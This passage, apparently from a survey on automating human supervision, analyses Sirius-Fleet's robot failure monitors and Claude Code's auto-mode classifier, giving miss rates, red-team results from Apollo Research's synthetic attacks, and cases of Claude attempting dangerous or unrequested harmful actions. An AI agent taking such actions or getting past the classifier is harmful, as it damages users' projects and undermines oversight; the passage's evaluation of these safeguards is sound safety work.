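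*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to many tasks with a system called Sirius-Fleet. All tasks share a model that predicts how the camera images will change, and each task has its own detectors for failures and unfamiliar states. People still had to supervise 100 runs for each of 12 simulated tasks and 60 for each of 10 real ones, or 1,800 runs in all, before the monitor could take over.

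Over three rounds, the robots' success rate without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% in the real tasks. With monitoring and human help, it was above 95% in both. The alarms' agreement with a person's interventions ranged from 45% for turning off a tap to 99% for placing a mug in a coffee machine. Both monitors were tested on slow manipulation tasks, where a person can usually correct a mistake after it happens.

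Sirius-Fleet also relaxes its alarm for unfamiliar states as the robot improves. If $u$ is the share of time the robot acts alone, the alarm threshold is at percentile

$$\theta=95.2-17.7\,e^{-3.2u}$$

of the distances between past states and the nearest cluster of familiar ones. (The printed formula has the human's share in place of $u$, apparently by mistake, since the alarm would then become stricter as the robot improved.) When the robot acts alone 20% of the time, the 14% most unusual states trigger the alarm. At 90%, only the top 6% do.

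This saves human effort but could hide the monitor's mistakes. After the first round, the person intervenes only when the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor misses a problem, the log records a moment the robot handled alone, which raises $u$ and relaxes the alarm further. Sirius-Fleet also updates its failure detector using only the latest round, so a missed problem can become an example of normal behaviour. The earlier monitor has some protection because it retrains on all rounds, including the fully supervised first one. The high success rates suggest that this loop did little damage in three rounds, but checking this in a longer deployment would require occasional periods of full supervision.

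### Replacing approvals in a coding agent

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of this handover in a deployed product. Since August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, so a classifier reviews many of the actions that users used to approve by hand. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, each person saw one clearly dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same commands.

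| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so with supervisors like these, handing over to the model loses little safety.

More attentive supervisors might do much better than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't harm their own projects. Real users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. People evidently push back when a request seems worth considering, so asking them fewer and more important questions might make them better supervisors.

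The classifier's error rates also depend heavily on the test, as do its versions and settings.

| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Real actions by the agent | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The last row comes from the outside test reported by Machine Heart, in which another AI model judged the actions and people checked its verdicts. A single miss rate isn't enough to decide whether the classifier is ready to replace a person. The rate must be measured on the kinds of action the agent will attempt.

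Real cases of dangerous actions are the hardest to collect. Anthropic explains that it had only 52 because each one required Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone to record and label it. The same shortage made a careful Pong program take so much human time to supervise. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode is now the default inside Anthropic too, so employees will presumably refuse fewer actions by hand, and one source of new labels will shrink.

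Deliberate attacks can partly replace it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that succeeded. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the old version missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, but this is a practical way to seek out catastrophes, as Saunders and colleagues recommended.

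Auto mode saves people a lot of effort. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had largely chosen their own mode and an AI model graded the harm, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.
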